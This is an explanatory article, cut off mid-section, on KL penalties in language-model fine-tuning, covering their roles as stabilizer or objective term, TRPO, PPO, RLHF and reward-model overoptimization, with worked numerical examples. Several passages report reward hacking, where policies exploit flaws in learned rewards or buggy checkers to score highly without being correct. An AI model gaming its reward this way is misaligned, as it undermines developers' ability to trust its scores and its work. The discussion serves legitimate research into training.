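# KL penalties in language-model fine-tuning: training stabilizer, training objective or preference of the model

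## What a KL penalty is and the three roles it can play

A KL penalty is a term that lowers a large language model's training score in proportion to how far its outputs have drifted from those of an earlier model. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler, after the two mathematicians who introduced this measure of drift. Developers use the penalty mainly in fine-tuning, when a model that has already learned to predict text is trained further for a purpose such as answering questions helpfully or solving mathematics problems. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes it as the most popular restraint on training with human feedback as of 2026, but adds in *Lecture 10* of the accompanying course that many recipes for reasoning models leave it out.

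People who work with the penalty disagree about its purpose. It may only keep training stable, or it may be part of the objective, so that a finished model counts as better partly for staying close to its earlier version. A stronger claim is that a model trained under the penalty comes to prefer staying close to its earlier version, and keeps that preference after training ends. Evidence for one of these claims is often not evidence for another, so it helps to distinguish them before looking at any particular method.

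### Policies, rewards and the reference model

Given a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a whole response (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026, *Probe with Participation Trophies*). A model is therefore a rule that gives each possible response a probability for each prompt. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of learning by trial and reward, call such a rule a policy and write it π. In classic reinforcement learning, a policy acts repeatedly in a changing environment. Lambert notes that the language-model case is usually much simpler: the prompt is the situation, the entire response is the one action, and then the episode ends.

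Fine-tuning by reinforcement learning repeats three steps. The model produces responses, each response receives a numerical score called the reward, and the training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

The source of the reward matters a good deal for the penalty. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) showed people four continuations of a passage and asked, for example, which was the most positive and happy. They then trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict the choices. It could score millions of new continuations, although people had compared only about 5,000 sets. Its output is a learned reward. A verifiable reward instead comes from a program that, for example, compares the final answer to an arithmetic problem with the known one or runs generated code against tests.

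*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends verifiable rewards wherever the task allows them. A checker returns the same score every time, while a learned reward is an approximation with gaps that a policy can find. Exploiting such gaps to score highly in ways the designers did not want is called reward hacking. Checkers have gaps too. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) planted realistic bugs in checkers for mathematics, code and structured tool calls, and search and optimization exploited them to produce answers with high reward and low correctness. Open-ended helpfulness has no checker, so a learned reward is often the only option there.

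A learned reward has one further weakness. The reward model of Ziegler and colleagues started out with human judgments of text from the original language model. If the policy begins to write very differently, the reward model has to score text unlike anything in its training data, and its scores mean less. That is one reason to hold the policy near a reference model, written π_ref, which is usually a frozen copy of the model at the start of fine-tuning. The usual objective is then:

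average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The coefficient β sets the price of drift. A larger β holds the policy closer to the reference.

### KL divergence

For a given prompt, the KL divergence of the policy from the reference is a sum over all possible responses y:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) · ln[π(y) / π_ref(y)]

The KL divergence is the log of how many times more likely the policy makes a response than the reference does, averaged over responses drawn from the policy. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

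Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, A, B and C. The reference model usually gives A, which has zero reward, and seldom gives C, which has the highest reward. Fine-tuning has shifted the probabilities as follows.

| Answer | Reward | Reference probability | New probability | Contribution to KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.40 · ln(0.40/0.70) = −0.224 |
| B | 1 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.40 · ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.188 |
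| C | 2 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.20 · ln(0.20/0.05) = 0.277 |

The contributions add up to 0.241 nats. Individual contributions can be negative, but the sum never is, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Average reward has risen from 0.35 to 0.80, so at β = 1 the penalized score is 0.80 − 0.24 = 0.56.

There are far too many possible responses to sum over, so training code samples responses from the policy, computes the log-probability of each under both models, and averages the differences. Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β during training to end at a KL of 10 nats on their sentiment task, which used 24-token continuations. At that KL, a continuation sampled from the tuned model is on average (geometric mean) e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely under the tuned model as under the original.

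The order of the two distributions matters, even though people often call this quantity a distance. Swapping them in the example gives a KL(π_ref ‖ π) of 0.205. For a policy that always answers C, KL(π ‖ π_ref) is ln(1/0.05), or about 3.0 nats, while KL(π_ref ‖ π) is infinite, because the reference gives A and B some probability and the policy gives them none. The first order averages over what the policy now produces, so it heavily penalizes responses that the reference would hardly ever give, but puts only a finite penalty on dropping old ones. The second averages over what the reference produces, so it penalizes the policy for dropping those responses.

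The standard penalty is KL(π ‖ π_ref). Lambert calls it the reverse KL, while Mao and colleagues call it the forward KL, so the order of the symbols identifies it more reliably than the name does.

### Three roles

An early paper by Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for the penalty. It rewards variety in the outputs, keeps the policy where the reward model is valid, and, in their style tasks, forms part of the task itself. In those tasks, they asked people to judge only style and relied on the penalty to keep the outputs coherent and relevant. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) kept the first two reasons. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, describes the reference as both a language prior and a trust region. Strictly, a trust region is the set of policies close enough to the current one for an update estimated from the current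 policy's samples to be reliable. This set moves with the policy, unlike a frozen reference.

Sorting the roles by what the KL term does is cleaner than sorting them by why someone added it. A stabilizer changes the path of training but not which policy would be best under perfect optimization, while an objective term changes which policy is best. An inherited preference is a disposition of the trained model itself to favor staying close to the reference model, even where training did not reward it.

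A designer's reason for adding a KL penalty can be misleading about its role. A penalty against a frozen reference model changes which policy is optimal, even if the designer added it only to protect against a faulty reward model. Such an objective term may also steady training without being a stabilizer in the strict sense. For example, *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) found that the penalty can stabilize learning from stale samples, which an older version of the policy produced.

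### A test for each role

**Would the best policy change if developers removed the term and optimization were perfect?** In the example it would, so the penalty is an objective term. Without the penalty, the best policy always answers C and earns a reward of 2. With β = 1, that policy scores 2 − 3.0 = −1.0, which is worse than the unchanged reference's 0.35. The best policy under the penalty mixes all three answers in proportions very close to the table's 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20. This policy is the tilted reference, obtained by multiplying each reference probability by exp(reward/β) and rescaling the results to sum to one.

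Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, make the same point in general. When one response has the highest reward, the unpenalized optimum puts all probability on it, even with perfect exploration and a perfect reward function. They regard this collapse as a flaw in the objective. A reader commenting on the forum version, *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, replied that collapse onto a truly optimal output is fine, and that anyone who wants diversity should put it in the reward. Both sides accept that the penalty changes the optimum, but they disagree about which optimum is desirable.

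Ties complicate the test a little. If B and C both earned 1 and A earned 0, as with a pass-or-fail check, every mixture of B and C would be equally good without a penalty. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that the unpenalized objective makes no reference to the original model, so it does not select among such mixtures. Any positive β selects the mixture that keeps B five times as likely as C. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) calls the penalty a prerequisite for non-degenerate optimal policies. That is slightly too strong when there are ties, because varied policies are among the optima even without the penalty, although the objective does not favor them.

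Perfect optimization is hypothetical. Ziegler and colleagues could estimate the true optimum on a task with a known reward, and their policy was still well short of it after two million samples, though longer training closed most of the gap. A KL penalty used as a stabilizer can therefore look much like one used as part of the objective in a short run.

**Does the reference move during training?** If developers replace the reference with the latest policy after every round, the divergence resets to zero, and a small step away from the new reference adds almost no penalty. The term can then slow the policy, but it doesn't keep it near any fixed point. In the three-answer problem with β = 1, repeatedly solving exactly and using the solution as the next reference raises the probability of C from 0.05 to 0.21, then 0.52, 0.78, 0.91 and 0.97. The formula and β are the same as before, but the policy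 now moves toward always choosing C, as it would with no penalty. A KL penalty with a moving reference therefore acts as a training stabilizer, which is how trust-region updates use divergence.

Resetting the reference only a few times weakens the penalty without removing it. Five rounds at β = 1, each solved exactly, end at the same policy as a single round at β = 0.2. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that, in practice, measuring divergence from the previous iteration's policy instead of the first policy effectively weakened the regularization.

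**Does the finished model favor closeness to the reference model where nothing rewarded it?** This test requires examining the finished model, while the other two require only the training recipe. The training code computes the penalty using the reference model, and neither the code nor the reference model is present in ordinary use. A finished model may well stay near its reference on familiar prompts, but that alone is weak evidence of what it favors, because training put it there. Lambert points out that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions near the starting model even without a penalty.

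Two models could both answer the example prompt with the probabilities in the table, one because it has only learned those probabilities and the other because it has a general disposition to answer as its reference would. No measurement on this prompt can tell them apart. The difference could appear only in a situation that training never scored, such as a choice between two plans, one of which would make the model's later behavior much less like the reference's. A tendency to stay close to the reference in such situations would count as an inherited preference only if it were consistent and had no better explanation, such as habit or a liking for ordinary text.

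### Terminal for whom

A terminal objective is something pursued for its own sake. The phrase "KL is a terminal objective" is ambiguous because it leaves out whether the training process or the trained model pursues it. It can mean that the training process counts closeness to the reference model directly, in addition to reward. This is true of any penalty to a fixed reference with β above zero, as the formula shows. It can also mean that the trained model values closeness for its own sake, which is a claim about the model's dispositions and does not follow from the formula.

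A preference for staying close to the original distribution can also belong to the designers. One question in the forum discussion of Korbak and colleagues' argument is whether this closeness has only instrumental value, if one wants a decision-maker, or inherent value, if one wants a store of human knowledge that answers questions. The discussion is about what people should want from a language model and leaves open what the model itself would favor.

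### Why the answer matters

If only the training process keeps a model close to its reference model, that closeness lasts only while training penalizes drift. The next developer to fine-tune the model may use no penalty, or may measure drift from the already altered model. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, show that later fine-tuning can weaken the results of an earlier stage. They trained several models for safety, using the standard objective with a KL penalty, and then fine-tuned them on grade-school mathematics. Scores for safety and helpfulness both fell as the models moved away from their safety-trained versions, although the mathematics data targeted neither.

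Greater capability raises a related worry, supported so far mostly by argument. A more capable model can find responses and plans that its reference would almost never have produced. If the model does not itself value staying close to the reference, it has no reason of its own to reject them outside training. An inherited preference for closeness might give it one, though it would be no guarantee. Training also instilled safe behavior, and in those experiments a modest amount of further training weakened it.

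## Trust-region methods: divergence from the previous policy

Trust-region methods measure divergence from the policy that produced the latest samples, so the reference policy changes after every round of training. Researchers first built these methods for simulated robots and video games. They are the clearest case of a KL term acting as a stabilizer, and a short derivation proves that it does so in an idealized setting.

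### Why samples go stale

Most reinforcement learning for language models uses policy gradients. The program samples responses and computes each one's advantage, which is its reward minus the policy's average reward. It then makes responses with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. In the three-answer example, the reference model's average reward is 0.35, so the advantages of A, B and C are −0.35, 0.65 and 1.65.

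These estimates describe the policy that produced the samples. To evaluate a different policy from the same samples, the program weights each sample by w, the response's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The weighted average is correct in expectation, but it becomes very noisy when the two policies differ a lot.

Suppose the program draws 20 answers from the reference, which answers C 5% of the time, and uses them to judge a policy that always answers C and whose true average reward is 2. Each C in the sample gets a weight of 20. There is a 36% chance that the sample contains no C, which makes the estimate 0. With one C the estimate is exactly 2, and with two it is 4, which is higher than the reward for any answer. If the new policy answers C 6% of the time and A slightly less often than the reference does, no weight exceeds 1.2 and the estimate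 is about as accurate as one from fresh samples.

Samples from the previous policy represent the new policy less well when responses are long. A language model picks one token at a time, and each choice changes the context for later ones, so the new policy soon reaches contexts that the old samples hardly cover. Training code usually corrects for the change in each token's probability but not for the change in contexts. This approximation is accurate only when the policy has changed little.

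### TRPO: a bound on how far to step

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, worked out how much such a shortcut can cost. Their method, TRPO, maximizes a surrogate objective L, which estimates the new policy's performance as if it still met the situations that the old policy meets. At the old policy, L and the true performance η have the same value and the same slope. A small enough step that raises L therefore raises η too, but the slope alone gives no idea of how small the step has to be. Their theorem fills that gap:

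η(new) ≥ L(new) − C · max KL(old ‖ new), where C = 4 · A_max · γ/(1−γ)²

The maximum runs over all situations. A_max is the largest advantage in absolute value, and γ is the discount factor, a number just below 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

In one proof in "Trust Region Policy Optimization", the old and new policies sample actions using shared random numbers, so they choose the same action except with a small probability α at each step. The surrogate is correct for their first disagreement, so only later disagreements cause errors, and the error shrinks like α². Close to the old policy, the gain from a step is therefore roughly proportional to the step's size, and the possible error to its square.

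The bound gives a training method that never makes the policy worse. The KL is zero at the old policy, so the right-hand side of the bound equals the true performance there. Any new policy that raises the right-hand side must raise the true performance by at least as much. This assumes that the advantages are known exactly, but in practice they are estimated.

The theoretical penalty is also far too strong to use. With γ = 0.99 and A_max = 1, C is 39,600, so a KL of just 0.0001 nats carries a penalty of about 4 units of performance. Schulman and colleagues found it hard to pick a smaller coefficient that worked reliably, so they replaced the penalty with a hard limit, maximizing L while keeping the KL below δ, which they set at 0.01 nats. They limited the average KL over situations because a separate limit for every situation would be impractical. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017)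 later gave the average limit some theoretical support by bounding how much performance one update can lose at a given δ.

The hard limit worked better than a fixed penalty in experiments on simulated robots. TRPO learned to swim, hop and walk with the same δ throughout. A closely related method with a fixed penalty coefficient did well on the two easier tasks, but its hopper and walker never learned to move forward, even with the best step size from a search.

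The original bound doesn't work for language models, because training normally does not discount later rewards, and γ = 1 makes C infinite. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) derives a version for responses of at most T tokens. Its correction is 2 · R_max · T(T−1) · D², where R_max is the largest absolute reward and D is the largest total variation at any token (half the sum of the absolute changes in probability). For a 1,000-token response with a pass-or-fail reward of 0 or 1, a D of just 0.001 gives a correction of about 2, twice the largest possible reward. The bound is a good reason to keep steps small, but it can't guarantee that steps of the size used in real training runs improve the policy.

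### PPO: clipping and the adaptive penalty

TRPO's constrained updates are complicated to compute. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski et al., 2017) proposed two simpler substitutes under the name PPO. Both allow several gradient steps on the same batch of samples. Without restraint, these repeated steps often produced destructively large updates.

The better-known variant clips the ratio w. For each sampled action with advantage A, it maximizes

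min( w·A, clip(w, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A )

where clip replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of it, and ε is typically 0.2. Take a token that had probability 0.30 when the model sampled it and has an advantage of +1. Raising its probability to 0.36 brings w to 1.2. Beyond that the expression stays at 1.2, so this sample gives no further push. With an advantage of −1, the push to lower the probability ends at 0.24. The minimum makes the rule one-sided. If updates from other samples have dragged the good token down to 0.21, w is 0.7 and the expression is also 0.7, so the sample still pulls the probability back up.

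Clipping removes the incentive to move the policy further, but it does not stop the policy from moving. In the three-answer example, it removes the incentive to raise B above 0.30, to raise C above 0.06 and to lower A below 0.56. These limits add up to only 0.92, so lowering A to 0.56 must raise B or C past its limit. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) points out that clipping does not define a formal trust region, although it has convergence guarantees of another kind.

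PPO's other variant subtracts a penalty from the objective, equal to β times the KL divergence between the pre-update and updated policies, and adjusts β after each update. β doubles if the measured KL is more than 1.5 times a target, and halves if it is less than the target divided by 1.5. Ziegler and colleagues later adjusted β in much the same way, but they measured KL from the frozen original model, so their controller regulated total drift rather than the size of each update.

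Schulman and colleagues compared the variants on seven simulated robotics tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. Clipping at ε = 0.2 scored 0.82, the best adaptive penalty 0.74 and the best fixed penalty 0.72. With neither clipping nor a penalty, the score was −0.39, mostly because of a very low score on one task. Clipping became the standard, but *KLip-PPO* (Colletti and Holzinger, 2026) proved that a KL penalty reproduces the gradient of the clipped objective exactly if its coefficient varies from sample to sample. That coefficient jumps at the edge of the clipping range.

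### Where repeated steps lead

For a single prompt, and with every step solved exactly, it is possible to calculate where a penalty on divergence from the previous policy takes the model. Let π_k be the policy after k steps. The next step looks for the policy π that maximizes

E_π[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_k)

where E_π is the average over responses drawn from π. Writing the KL as an average under π and collecting the logarithms turns this into

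β · ln Z_k − β · KL(π ‖ π_{k+1}), with π_{k+1}(y) = π_k(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z_k

Z_k is the constant that makes the new probabilities sum to one. It does not depend on π, and a KL is never negative, so the best choice is π = π_{k+1}. In other words, each step multiplies the probability of every response by exp(r/β) and rescales. Over K steps these factors compound:

π_K(y) ∝ π_0(y) · exp(K·r(y)/β)

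If a response has a reward Δ lower than the best one, its probability relative to the best is multiplied by exp(−Δ/β) at every step, so it shrinks toward zero. A larger β slows this, but for any fixed β the end point is still the policy that would be best with no penalty. The table shows the three-answer example at β = 1.

| Steps | A | B | C | KL from previous policy | KL from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
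| 0 | 0.700 | 0.250 | 0.050 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.389 | 0.211 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.133 | 0.350 | 0.517 | 0.28 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 0.027 | 0.194 | 0.779 | 0.16 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 0.004 | 0.084 | 0.912 | 0.07 | 2.54 |
| 5 | 0.001 | 0.033 | 0.967 | 0.02 | 2.79 |

No single step moves the policy by more than 0.28 nats, yet after five steps it is 2.79 nats from the original, close to the 3.0 nats of a policy that always answers C. The penalty slows the policy's movement without changing where it ends up. A frozen reference would have kept the policy at the values in the row for one step, however long training went on.

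If the reward has a flaw, a trust-region method still moves the policy, in smaller steps, toward the response that exploits the flaw most, which is a concern for safety.

Lee, Lyou and colleagues (2026), in *QUATRO*, derive the same exponential form for a step with a hard KL limit, where each prompt ends up with its own coefficient. When β changes from step to step, the policy still converges to the unpenalized optimum as long as the sum of the 1/β terms grows without bound. A coefficient that started at 1 and doubled at every step would break this condition, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … never exceeds 2. The policy would instead converge to the tilted reference for β = 0.5. PPO's rule guards against this by halving β whenever the steps become too small.

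The result also holds when the order of the KL is reversed. The derivation uses KL(new ‖ old), as does the PPO penalty in *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026), while the original TRPO and PPO papers use KL(old ‖ new). *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that TRPO's improvement guarantee holds for both orders. With KL(old ‖ new), an exact step multiplies each probability by β/(λ − r), where λ makes the probabilities sum to one. Higher-reward answers still gain on lower-reward ones at every step, and the limit is the same. The intermediate policies differ because this order only lightly penalizes making a rare answer common, so the first step raises C to 0.44 instead of 0.21.

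### Where the result weakens

Even with exact steps, a run that ends at step K reaches only the tilted reference for β/K. The rarer the best answer was at the start, the further this is from the optimum. In the example, C overtakes B at the second step. If C had started with a probability of one in a million, it would have needed 13 steps to overtake B, and a program that learns from samples might never have drawn C.

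Neural networks cannot represent every policy, so the penalty can prevent training from reaching the optimum instead of only delaying it. As an extreme case, suppose a network could produce only two policies, the original one and one that always answers C. At β = 1, always answering C scores worse than keeping the original policy, so every step keeps the original policy. The reference therefore never changes either, and training never reaches the unpenalized optimum, although the network can represent it. The penalty still meets the definition of a stabilizer, since perfect optimization of the reward would choose C, but it also determines which policy training produces.

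Real networks change smoothly, which makes such traps less severe. KL from the current policy is at its minimum, zero, when the policy has not moved, so its slope there is also zero. The penalty therefore can't halt gradient training at a point where small changes would still raise the reward. It can affect which stopping point the policy reaches, because it discourages large steps that might move the policy out of a poor region or into one.

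The penalty has a more lasting effect when answers tie for the highest reward. In the tied version of the example, where B and C both earn 1, each exact step multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. In the limit, A disappears and B remains five times as likely as C, a ratio that the reward does not determine. Plain gradient ascent on the scores that the network assigns to each answer would lead to a larger ratio, because it raises B's score faster than C's. Ties are normal when rewards are pass-or-fail and each problem has many correct solutions, so even a penalty used purely as a stabilizer can influence which solutions the finished model is most likely to produce.

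### Trust regions built for language models

PPO's clipping was developed on tasks with few actions or simple continuous ones. A language model chooses among 100,000 or more tokens, most of them very unlikely, and clipping limits changes in probability much more tightly for rare tokens than for common ones. Qi and colleagues give the example of a token whose probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01. The ratio of its new probability to its old one is 100, far outside the clipping range, although its probability has risen by only about one percentage point. A token that falls from 0.99 to 0.80 has a ratio of 0.81 and is not clipped, although its probability has fallen by 19 points.

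*TROLL* (Becker, Freymuth and colleagues, 2025) replaces clipping with a KL limit enforced at every token. If the new next-token distribution has moved too far from the old one, the method projects it back to the nearest distribution within the limit, which is a blend of the old and new distributions on a log scale. An added term then pulls the network toward the projected distribution. The projection preserves the gradient that clipping would cut off at its boundary. Projecting over the whole vocabulary would take too much computation, but 5 to 10 tokens usually hold 99.999% of the probability, so the method keeps only those.

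On mathematics problems, TROLL generally raised success rates by 3 to 10 percentage points over clipping. The two methods intervened on roughly the same share of tokens, so the gain did not come simply from restraining more of them. In a test of different KL limits, a tighter limit slowed training but did not change the level it converged to, as one would expect of a stabilizer. A looser limit gave worse final results. The derivation above cannot account for this because it assumes that every step is exact. TROLL uses the projection only during training.

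Becker and colleagues wanted a better approximation than clipping. Other recent methods address a problem that older reinforcement learning mostly did not have. Large training systems use one program, the inference engine, to generate responses quickly, and another, the training engine, to compute gradients. Because the two differ in numerical precision and implementation, they can assign different probabilities to the same token even with identical model weights. The samples then come from a slightly different policy than the one being trained, even before the first update.

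Qi and colleagues studied this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve, so a stable method should approach 100% accuracy. Without a trust region, the gap between the engines grew during training until performance collapsed. Their method, Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), kept the gap small and came close to a perfect score. In its simplest form, DPPO compares the sampled token's probability under the two policies. If the difference exceeds a threshold and the update would widen it, DPPO leaves that token out of the gradient. According to *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026), DPPO limits absolute changes in probability, whereas PPO limits relative ones.

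Training stability can depend on which distribution the divergence is measured from. Many open-source systems recompute the old policy's probabilities in the training engine and measure divergence from those. When Qi and colleagues made this one change to a stable DPPO run, it collapsed. According to the theory, this happened because the samples came from the inference engine, and limiting the distance from any other distribution does not keep the estimates reliable.

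They also traced the damage to a small group of updates. Starting from the unstable method with no trust region, they blocked only updates that had cut the probability of a token in a below-average response by 0.5 or more. These made up at most 0.5% of all updates, and blocking them prevented the collapse. A looser threshold of 0.8 did not. This is good causal evidence, but it comes from one small model and one set of problems. In larger runs, with models of up to 30 billion parameters, DPPO learned faster and more stably than clipping.

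Agents, models that carry out long tasks with tools, widen the gap further. Lambert, who worked on TMax, a training recipe for agents that use a computer's command line, reports that instabilities did not appear in tasks of fewer than five model turns and grew once a task ran past ten. *GLM-5* (2026), a technical report by Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University on a 744-billion-parameter model, describes two masks for this kind of problem. The mask for reasoning tasks discards a token if the training engine makes it more than twice or less than half as likely as the inference engine does. Ordinary clipping applies to the remaining tokens.

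For agent tasks, the GLM-5 team runs generation and training at the same time, and the inference engine may receive new weights several times during one response. Several versions of the policy may therefore have produced that response, and storing every past version would be impractical. Instead, the team records each token's probability at sampling and compares it with the probability under the current policy. The system excludes tokens from the gradient when the ratio of the two falls outside a set range, and it discards whole responses that began under too old a version of the model. Small discrepancies can matter a great deal. When part of the model's attention mechanism used a selection routine that could return different results on identical inputs, performance degraded drastically after only a few training steps.

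Lv, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training*, treat such masks as additions that stabilize the gradient without altering the objective. This is formally correct, because the reward stays the same and the reference point moves with the sampler. But a mask also biases the gradient by removing some tokens more often than others, and the GLM-5 team openly accept some bias in exchange for stability. Unlike a KL penalty from the previous policy, a mask for engine mismatch need not fade as the policy settles, because the engines' outputs can differ even when the weights have stopped changing. The mask can therefore keep excluding the same kinds of tokens throughout the run and affect the final model, even though it is not part of the objective.

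## RLHF with PPO: divergence from a fixed model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to score well under a reward model trained on human judgments. The standard version uses PPO, which limits how far each update moves the policy from the previous one. It also subtracts from the reward a penalty for divergence from a fixed reference model. Unlike the limit on each update, this penalty changes which policy is optimal.

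### Two divergence controls in one update

The recipe that Ziegler and colleagues used in 2019 repeats four steps:

1. The current policy writes a response y to each prompt in a batch.
2. The reward model gives each response a score r.
3. The program looks up the probability of the response under the policy and under the frozen reference, and replaces the score with R = r − β · ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)].
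4. PPO takes several gradient steps on the batch with R as the reward. Clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability far from its value at sampling.

The program then discards the batch, and the updated policy becomes the starting point for the next round of clipping. In the style tasks, each batch held 1,024 responses and a run used 2 million, so this starting point changed almost 2,000 times. The reference in step 3 stayed the same throughout the run.

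Averaged over the policy's own responses, the subtracted term is β times the KL divergence. The recipe therefore aims at this objective, averaged over prompts:

J(π) = E_π[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Suppose that in the three-answer example the policy now gives answer C 15% of the time, three times as often as the reference. With β = 1, the penalty reduces C's reward from 2 to 2 − ln 3, or 0.90. Clipping with ε = 0.2 removes the incentive to push C above 18% in this round, but the next round sets a new limit relative to the updated policy. The penalty is always measured from the reference, so it keeps growing as C becomes more common. At 18%, C's reward after the penalty is 2 − ln 3.6, or 0.72.

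### The exact optimum

To find where this process ends, take a single prompt and look for the probabilities that maximize J. They have to sum to one, and a Lagrange multiplier λ enforces that condition. In the proof that *From Approximation to Emergence* gives, setting the derivative for each response to zero yields

r(y) − β · (ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)] + 1) + λ = 0

Since β and λ are the same for every response, r(y) − β · ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)] must be the same too. In other words, at the optimum every response has the same penalized reward. Solving for π gives the tilted reference:

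π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Average reward is linear in the probabilities and the KL divergence is strictly convex, so this is the only peak of J. For the three answers at β = 1, Z is 1.749.

| Answer | Reference | Reference × exp(reward) | Optimum | Penalized reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.700 | 0.400 | 0.56 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.680 | 0.389 | 0.56 |
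| C | 0.05 | 0.369 | 0.211 | 0.56 |

This policy is 0.25 nats from the reference and earns an average reward of 0.81. More training does not change it, because a policy gradient makes a response more likely only if its reward beats the average, and no response's reward in the last column does. A trust-region method with the same β would pass through this policy and end up always choosing C. With a frozen reference, this mixture remains the best policy, so by the first test the penalty in RLHF is an objective term.

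The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards. If one response earns Δ more than another, the tilt multiplies its odds relative to the other by exp(Δ/β). Doubling every reward therefore has the same effect as halving β, while adding a constant to every reward has no effect. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model to have mean 0 and variance 1 on text from the original model, which made values of β comparable between runs.

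As in a trust-region step, the objective equals a constant minus β · KL(π ‖ π*), so maximizing it is the same as minimizing divergence from the tilted reference π*. Lambert notes that this equivalence holds only when the objective includes the penalty, and uses it to contrast RLHF with supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate a fixed set of example responses, which minimizes a divergence in the opposite order, KL(data ‖ π).

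### A budget for drift

Mathematically, β is a price: it fixes how much extra reward justifies a given amount of drift. Ziegler and colleagues often used it differently. They found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KLs, which made the resulting models hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose a target KL and let a controller adjust β during training:

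e = clip((KL − target)/target, −0.2, 0.2)

new β = β · (1 + 0.1 · e)

The sentiment task had a KL target of 10 nats, so a measured KL of 11 makes e equal to 0.1 and raises β by 1%. At 12 nats or more, the clip limits the increase to 2%, and at 8 or less, β falls by 2%. At the maximum rate of increase, β takes about 35 updates to double. The target for vividly descriptive continuations was 6 nats. For summarization, β stayed fixed at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts.

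The controller lowers β whenever the policy's KL divergence from the reference is below the target, which lets the policy move further away. If someone doubled all the rewards, a well-working controller would settle at twice the β and the same policy. In the three-answer example, a target of 0.25 nats leads to β = 1 and a target of 1.11 nats to β = 0.5. The best policy is still a tilted reference in both cases, so the penalty is still an objective term. But the final β is just the value needed to meet the target, and doesn't measure how much the designers cared about staying close.

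According to Lambert, developers now generally use a small fixed β or none at all instead of the adaptive controller, and a rewrite of the open-source training library TRL removed its controller.

### The penalty as early stopping

If the KL penalty only limits drift, training without it and stopping early enough should give the same benefit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports an experiment directly relevant to this.

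They needed to measure true quality many times, and human ratings were too expensive. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters therefore took the place of human judgment. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used these labels to train and test proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. PPO then trained a policy from the GPT-3 series, with 1.2 billion parameters, to score well with a proxy. As training went on, the gold score first rose and then fell, even as the proxy score kept improving. Writing d for the square root of the KL from the initial policy, the gold score followed the curve

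gold score = d · (a − b · ln d)

where a and b depend on such things as the size of the proxy and the amount of data behind it.

These runs had no KL penalty. In a further set, with a 1.2-billion-parameter proxy, Gao and colleagues varied the penalty and found that the gold score depended only on the KL the policy had reached. A penalized run followed the same gold-score curve as an unpenalized one but stopped earlier along it, an effect they likened to early stopping. The penalty did raise the proxy score at any given KL, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores, so they left it out of all their other experiments.

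The theory predicts the higher proxy score. The tilted reference maximizes the penalized score, so no policy at the same KL can earn more reward. An unpenalized run that stops at that KL can end at a different policy with less reward. In the three-answer example, plain gradient ascent on the network's score for each answer first favors B, which the policy samples more often than C. When the KL reaches 0.25 nats, the policy gives A, B and C probabilities of about 0.36, 0.56 and 0.09. Its average reward is 0.73, compared with 0.81 for the tilted reference at the same KL.

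Early stopping doesn't always lose reward in this way. Exact trust-region steps pass through a series of tilted references, so stopping partway gives the same policy as a suitable fixed penalty, but PPO's steps are not exact. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the penalized and unpenalized runs had different proxy scores at equal KL, so they must have produced different policies, even though their gold-model scores were equal. The two methods are therefore equivalent in average true reward, but not necessarily in other behavior, such as how varied the model's answers are.

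The result is also limited because it comes from reading overlapping curves in a single setup with 2022 models, and Gao and colleagues warned that it might be particularly sensitive to training settings. They also could not explain why PPO's own limit on step size, which indirectly slows drift from the initial model, seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty. KL is also a poor measure for comparing different methods. Drawing n responses and keeping the one with the best proxy score produces a KL divergence of only about ln n − 1 nats for large n, or 5.9 nats for n = 1,000, while reinforcement learning used far more KL for a similar gain. Still, within this setup, developers could have replaced the penalty with a well-chosen stopping point and lost no measurable quality. That supports treating the penalty as a tool, although it is formally part of the objective.

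### Bayesian inference or a useful hack

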